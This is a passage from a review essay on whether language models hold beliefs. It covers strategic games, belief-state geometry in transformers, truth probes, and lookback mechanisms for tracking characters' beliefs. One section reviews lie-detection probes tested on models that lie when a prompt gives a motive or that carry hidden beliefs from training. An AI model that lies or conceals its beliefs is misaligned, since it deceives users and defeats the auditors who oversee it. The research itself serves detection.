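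GPT-4o asked for 19 by default, but prompts could make it play at other depths, including greater ones. Manning and Horton wrote prompts that told it to think a certain number of steps ahead, then mixed the prompts in the proportions that best matched the students' choices. They tested this mixture, without refitting it, on 1,500 games drawn at random from 883,320 new ones and played by 4,500 people. In the average game, the mixture gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without such prompts, and 1.48 times as much as a standard cognitive hierarchy model did.

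### When only the story changes

If a model computes its move from the incentives, its move should not change when the same game is told as a different story. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote 40 stories for each of seven standard economic games and varied the amounts at stake within every story. They used some of the stories to fit a simple equation that predicts a model's choices from the payoffs. They then compared its predictions for a story they had held back with those of an equation fitted to that story.

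The measure of the difference between the two equations runs from 0, when they are interchangeable, to 1. It averaged 0.35 for four small or older models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The average was 0.05 for choices between lotteries, and about 0.20 for both two-player payoff tables and guessing games like "guess two-thirds of the average". It was between 0.46 and 0.53 for four games about sharing, trust and cooperation.

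These figures probably overstate how much the stories matter. The measure is how often the two predictions fall into different bins, and a small difference can put them there. When Dong and colleagues predicted choices from the story as well as the payoffs, the share of variation they could explain rose by 0.08 on average without written reasoning and by 0.03 with it.

The stories' effect is also ambiguous in the games where it is largest. In a trust game, one player sends money to another and hopes to get some back. A story that makes the partner seem more reliable gives a sensible player a reason to send more, even though the payoffs are the same. The payoff tables are a clearer test of whether models use beliefs about others. Asking models to reason in writing reduced the difference there by 80%. DeepSeek-R1's play followed the incentives, with a difference of 0.05 and a move that belonged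 to some Nash equilibrium in 99.5% of cases. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, written reasoning raised the difference by 21%, perhaps because it led the models to consider whether an offer was fair in that particular story.

### Retrieval or computation

If models play by retrieving familiar solutions, that would explain why Georgousis and colleagues' models kept using the standard strategy after it stopped working, and why even reasoning models went wrong when a multiplier changed from two-thirds to four-thirds. But retrieval explains the ring game results very poorly. The sequence was new and extrapolating its pattern gives wrong answers, yet two of the four models still got about 86% of the moves right. Retrieval also doesn't easily explain why reasoning models did well in Ackerman's game, which had unusual moves and costs, or why DeepSeek-R1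 played payoff tables the same way regardless of the story that came with them.

If models compute their moves from the rules and from what they expect of others, those successes are easy to understand, but Claude 4 Sonnet's result in the four-thirds game is hard to explain. It could state the rules and reply correctly to any guess it was given, so it should have reached at least 66.7. Neither account easily explains Ackerman's finding that capable models overlook their own ignorance. A model that tracked everyone's knowledge by one general method should notice when it has left the room itself, and it is hard to see which familiar text would teach a model to make an exception for itself.

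The evidence best fits a combined explanation, in which recent models can carry out long chains of reasoning about other players, but whether they start one depends on the prompt. Zhang and Sarkar's prompts described the opponent's thinking, while Kader and Lee's left the models to consider it on their own. GPT-4o changed its depth of reasoning when Manning and Horton told it to. Progress could also explain part of the contrast, because most of the failures come from models of 2023 to 2025 and the ring results from models of 2026. Running the four-thirds game on current models, with and without a remark about how the other players think, would show how much the remark matters.

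In nearly all of the successes, the models wrote out their reasoning, so most of these successes can't be credited to the network alone. The exception is a group of recent models that informed a teammate at the right times in Ackerman's game, even though they had to choose each move with a single token. Their networks therefore distinguished a teammate who had missed a change from one who hadn't, but we can't tell from the moves alone whether they used anything like a representation of what the teammate believed.

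## What do the network's internal states add to the output probabilities?

Two networks can give the next token the same probabilities even though their internal states differ in ways that affect their later predictions. Suppose a machine prints pairs of letters, using only A and B. It picks the first letter of each pair with a fair coin. On its "repeat" setting, it then prints the same letter again, and on its "reverse" setting, it prints the other one. An observer who is certain of either setting gives A a probability of 0.5 as the first letter. But an observer who is certain of "repeat" expects AA or BB, while one who is certain of "reverse" expects AB or BA.

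Let b be an observer's credence that the machine is on "repeat". Her probability that the first letter is A is 0.5 whatever b is, so it doesn't reveal b. Once an A appears, her probability for a second A is b. A researcher who sees only a model's outputs could therefore find b by reading the probabilities after the first letter. Looking inside the network might reveal b sooner and show whether the network uses it.

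### Beliefs about a source of text

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such beliefs in small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They generated the training text with hidden Markov processes, which move between states that an observer can't see and output a token at each move. To predict the tokens well, an observer has to work out which state the process is in.

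Write η for a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state. For each token x, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i prints x and moves to state j. After seeing x, an ideal observer's new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of x. This is Bayes' rule for a quantity that changes while the observer watches.

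One of their examples is a process that prints 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeats. Its three states are Zero, One and Random, named for what each prints next. An observer starts by giving each state a probability of 1/3. If the observer sees a 1, the process was twice as likely to have been in One as in Random, because One always prints 1 and Random does so half the time. The process has then moved to its next state, so the new belief is 2/3 for Random and 1/3 for Zero. If the next digit is 0, the same calculation gives 1/2 for Zero and 1/2 for One.

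An observer who had seen "01" would instead be certain of Random. In both cases the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But "00" follows "01" half the time and never follows "10".

With three hidden states, every possible belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner stands for certainty about one state. In the first main experiment, the beliefs that an ideal observer could reach formed an intricate fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 numbers that made up the trained network's last internal state for every possible input. They then used linear regression to find a table W and a constant c such that

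b ≈ Wa + c

where a is the list of 64 numbers and b is the ideal observer's belief after the same input. The resulting points reproduced the fractal. A regression with this many numbers to work with might seem able to produce any shape, so they shuffled the pairing of inputs and beliefs, and all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. A map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the remaining 80%.

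The second experiment used the repeat-or-reverse machine, which prints two random digits and then a third that repeats the second if the first is 0 and reverses it if the first is 1. No single layer, including the last, contained the full set of beliefs, but the layers together did. Distances between the beliefs read from the network closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (R² = 0.95) and matched distances between next-token probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept distinctions that its current output didn't express. The last layer has to determine only the next token, so the network can lose the other distinctions before that point.

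A transformer may not need to store beliefs this way, since it can look back at the whole text at every step. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the second process perfectly, although a linear map can't recover the beliefs from it. They also say they did not test whether trained networks use the stored beliefs to calculate new ones. Their processes had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For ordinary language, the full set of beliefs would need more dimensions than a network's internal state has, so a network could hold at most a compressed version.

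Even a perfect belief of this kind would be about the source of the text. The coin lands heads on 60% of tosses, but 70% of written reports say heads. A second coin might land heads only half the time but have reporters who exaggerate more, so that 70% of its reports also say heads. If the two streams of reports are otherwise alike, they are the same text source, and distinguishing between the coins would not help a network predict them. But someone with beliefs about the coins should have a credence of 0.6 in heads for the first and 0.5 for the second.

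### Probes for truth

To find beliefs about the world, researchers have trained probes to read from a network's internal state whether a statement is true. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained probes on statements known to be true or false, on subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements. Accuracy was still high when they tested the probes on a subject left out of the training.

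Collin Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did without labels. Their probe reads the internal state for a statement and for its negation, and outputs the numbers p₊ and p₋. Training minimises

(1 − p₊ − p₋)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as coherent credences would. The second term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 are penalised by 0.16, but 0.99 and 0.01 by only 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards certainty even if the model is only 60% confident, so the probe's output can show which side the model favours but can't be a credence.

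In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt both kinds of probe. Azaria and Mitchell's datasets contained sentences such as "Penguins can fly" but no negated ones such as "Penguins cannot fly". The probes trained with labels were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but only 40% to 60% accurate when negations were added, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes trained without labels had a very low penalty on simple statements and their negations, but were only 50% to 57% accurate.

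A probe can have a low penalty and still be no more accurate than chance, because the penalty doesn't depend on which sentences are true. A probe that outputs 1 for every sentence without "not" and 0 for every sentence with it has a penalty of zero and is right half the time. Burns and colleagues adjust the internal states to hide which sentence contains the negation, but some of the rebuilt probes could still distinguish sentences with the negation from those without it.

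More varied sentences would remove this particular shortcut, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a deeper problem would remain. To label statements for training, researchers have to use settled facts, which are also widely believed and easy to verify online. A probe that detects "true and widely believed" would do as well on such data as one that detects truth. The two would differ on questions that people get wrong or haven't settled, where a truth probe would be most useful. Requiring coherence wouldn't rule out such a probe either, since the probability that a statement is both true and widely believed and the probability that it isn't also add up to 1.

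### Four standards applied to a recent probe

These failures led the same two philosophers, Herrmann and Levinstein, to propose four standards for a belief-like representation. They require accuracy because true beliefs should help to explain why a model performs well, and they would test it only on questions where the model has had every chance to learn the answer. They also require coherence, in meaning as well as logic. The representation should give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and should also work for compound sentences.

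Uniformity requires one method of decoding to work across topics, because otherwise a researcher couldn't trust a probe on questions whose answers she doesn't already know. Herrmann and Levinstein report that Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the direction separating true statements from false ones can differ between positive and negated statements about the same cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark tested the fourth standard, use, by asking a model whether a statement was true while altering the model's internal state along the supposed truth direction. If the model's probabilities for "True" and "False" shift accordingly, that is evidence that the model uses the representation.

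*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) is a recent case to judge by these standards. It introduces Did-You-Lie, a probe that reads a model's internal activity on a follow-up question, and compares it with three other detectors. The paper tests them on 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, that lie because a prompt gives them a motive, and on 13 reasoning models that acquired hidden beliefs through training.

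The probe is fairly accurate when the lie comes from a prompt, and it improves with the capability of the model it reads. Its uniformity is poor. Every detector that relies on internal activity or token probabilities got much worse on the models with trained-in beliefs, although Did-You-Lie kept the most signal. Detection scores don't settle whether the probe meets the standards of coherence and use. To test coherence, one would check that a model's assertion and its denial of the same statement never both count as honest. Testing use would require changing the activity that the probe reads and seeing whether the model's answers change as well.

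On the trained models, only a judge that read the chain of thought still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney attributes this partly to the hidden beliefs having been verified by reading chains of thought. Any test of a belief probe has a similar problem, because it needs some other evidence of what the model believes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests lie probes on types of lie missing from their training, which is a good check of uniformity. In its data, a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This definition treats the model's usual answer as its belief, so a probe trained on this data can't provide independent evidence that the usual answer expresses a belief. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what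 models believe.

### Reading and steering beliefs about a character

Researchers can correctly label what a character in a story should believe without knowing what the model believes, because the story fixes the answer. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories from BigToM, a set of theory-of-mind tasks. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers added a statement to each story, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and labelled both whether it was true in the story and whether the character believed it.

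They ran the stories through Mistral-7B, a small open model, and trained a separate probe on each of its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads could not predict what Noor believed, but those on a small group of heads in the middle layers did so with over 80% accuracy.

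The second result is informative because no single feature of the text determines what Noor believes. "It contains oat milk" matches her belief if she missed the swap, and "it contains almond milk" matches it if she saw the swap. A linear probe can't combine two separate facts in this either-or way, so the network must have combined them already. That doesn't show that the network uses the combination, because a large network mixes its inputs in so many ways that a probe may find combinations that have no effect on the rest of the network.

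Zhu and colleagues therefore shifted the activity of the most informative heads while the model answered questions about the characters' beliefs. They used directions taken from the probes, and random directions for comparison. Each cell below shows the percentage of correct answers on true-belief stories, then on false-belief stories, then the percentage of stories answered correctly in both versions.

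| Direction of the push | Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 / 33 / 31 | 73 / 47 / 37 |
| Random | 97 / 33 / 32 | 72 / 49 / 40 |
| The character believes the statement | 96 / 30 / 29 | 73 / 50 / 42 |
| The statement is false | 84 / 49 / 41 | 65 / 46 / 44 |
| The character believes it and it is false | 85 / 66 / 58 | 63 / 74 / 38 |

The third row shows that a direction that predicts a character's belief need not affect the model's answers. The direction came from probes, but pushing Mistral's activity along it changed the answers no more than a random push did. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a stronger signal about the facts overrode it, which fits the effect of weakening that signal in the fourth row.

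Pushing Mistral's activity along the direction in the last row doubled its accuracy on false beliefs. Random pushes of the same kind did almost nothing, so this is good evidence that the activity can affect the answers, but weaker evidence that the direction represents a character's belief. "The character believes it and it is false" also describes a false-belief story, so the push may partly have made the model treat every story as one. DeepSeek's results suggest something like this. Its false-belief accuracy rose by 27 points and its true-belief accuracy fell by 10, but the share of stories with both versions right barely changed and ended slightly below the figure for random pushes. Mistral improved on that measure, perhaps because the push weakened a strong bias towards the facts, which had hidden some existing sensitivity to what characters saw.

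### How a lookback works

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, go further and propose the steps by which a model arrives at a character's belief. In one of their stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, and should answer "unknown" if that character has no way of knowing. Most of their experiments examine Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an 80-layer model from Meta.

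In a lookback, the network places one copy of a piece of information (the address) beside other information that may be useful later (the payload), and moves another copy (the pointer) to a later point in the text. Attention then matches the pointer with the address and brings the payload forward, much as a cloakroom attendant finds a coat by matching the two halves of a numbered ticket. For the question of what Bob believes the bottle contains, the steps are as follows.

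1. The network marks the order in which things appear. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first object and the cup the second, and beer is the first drink and coffee the second.
2. At the word "beer", it stores "first character, first object" as an address, with "first drink" as the payload. At "coffee", it stores the equivalent for Carla and the cup.
3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so "first character, first object" reaches the final token as a pointer. It matches the address at "beer" and retrieves "first drink". This is the binding lookback.
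4. "First drink" now serves as a pointer itself and retrieves the word "beer". This is the answer lookback.

The evidence comes from interchange interventions, in which researchers run the model on two stories and copy part of its internal state from one run into the other. The copied state is one the network reaches by itself, unlike a state that researchers create by pushing activations in an artificial direction.

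The most persuasive experiment separates the pointer from the word it retrieves. The first story is the one above, with a question about Carla's cup, so the answer is "coffee". In the second, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, so the answer is "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied the final token's state from the second run into the first. Copying it at a layer after 56 changed the answer to "tea", as we would expect if the network had already retrieved the word. Copying it at a layer between 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer".

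"Beer" isn't the right answer to either question. It makes sense only if the copied state meant "first drink", which is tea in the second story and beer in the first. If the state had encoded a particular word or a general impression of the correct answer, copying it would not have produced "beer". The result was consistent across 80 pairs of stories.

Other interventions tested the earlier steps. Swapping the states at the two drink words at layers 33 to 38 changed the answer to the other drink. Swapping the order marks on the characters and objects at layers 20 to 34 had the same effect, but only when the researchers held the states at the drink words fixed. Otherwise, the address and the pointer changed together and still matched, so the answer stayed the same, as the proposed mechanism predicts.

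### What one character saw

Some stories add a sentence saying whether Bob can observe Carla's actions. If he can, the model has to treat him as knowing what Carla did. Prakash and colleagues propose that it does this with a third lookback. In their account, the network attaches a mark to the sentence about who can see whom. When it processes the question, it uses a copy of that mark to retrieve information about the person observed.

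To test this, they took a story in which one character couldn't observe the other, so the answer was "unknown", and copied in states from a version in which he could. Replacing only the states for the sentence about observing worked at layers 10 to 23. Replacing only those for the question and what followed it worked after layer 31. Between these ranges, neither replacement worked alone, but both together did. We would expect this from the ticket comparison, because replacing only one half of a ticket leaves two numbers that don't match.

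What the third lookback retrieves is less certain. The evidence suggests that it retrieves the order mark of the person observed, which would let the model use Carla's address to answer a question about Bob. Prakash and colleagues say that stories with two characters can't settle this.

These interventions give strong evidence about how the model uses its internal states, which decoding alone couldn't provide. It is less clear whether they reveal how the model understands beliefs. The first two lookbacks would work equally well for answering "What did Bob put in the bottle?", which isn't about beliefs, and earlier researchers had already found similar mechanisms in tasks that don't involve minds. The drinks are never swapped, so the characters in these stories sometimes lack information but are never mistaken. The prompt also states that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform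 or can observe. Pi and colleagues had found that the hard step for GPT-4 was inferring what a person knows from what she can see, and here the instructions supply most of that step.

### Do the mechanisms hold in other stories?

Prakash and colleagues repeated several interventions on stories from BigToM, where characters do hold false beliefs. In Llama-3-70B, the same kinds of information appeared at depths similar to those in their own stories. For example, the pointer to the answer was present at layers 33 to 51, compared with 34 to 52 in their own stories. They call this evidence preliminary because the BigToM stories don't allow all the controlled changes the full set of experiments needs.

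They also found that the directions holding this information differed between the two sets of stories. A pointer can therefore have the same function in both sets, but a probe trained on simple stories may fail to detect it elsewhere. Truth probes fail in a similar way on negated sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that such a representation could still count as uniform if researchers had a theory for locating it in each new case, but the lookback experiments don't yet provide one.

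The directions that Zhu and colleagues found transferred to some extent to a different type of question. When they took directions from questions about what a character believes and applied them to questions about what she will do, Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 30% to 40%, and the share of stories with both versions right rose from 26% to 33%. But all of these questions were about BigToM stories, which share a common structure, so the results don't show that the directions transfer to other kinds of story.

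Llama-3.1-405B and the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B also showed the lookback pattern on the original stories. Both models already did well on the task, and the researchers ran their interventions only on stories that the models answered correctly. Many other models failed too often to qualify. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, was right 53% of the time when the story didn't specify who could observe whom and 39% when it did. We don't know whether such models have a faulty version of the lookback mechanism or rely on something else.

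With a third character, object and drink added, all three of the successful models could still answer when the story didn't include information about who could observe whom, and Qwen2.5-14B used the same two lookbacks to do so. None of them reliably solved the version in which characters could observe one another, so the step that deals with what someone else saw has the least evidence of generality.

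The lookback also starts from a sentence that states who can observe whom. In the stories that earlier models failed on, the reader had to infer this from a transparent bag or from an object left in plain view. A researcher could run one story with a glass jar and another with an opaque one, then copy the model's internal state at the word "glass" into the opaque version. If the same lookback then led the model to treat the character as knowing the contents, it would cover visibility that a story only implies as well as visibility that it states.
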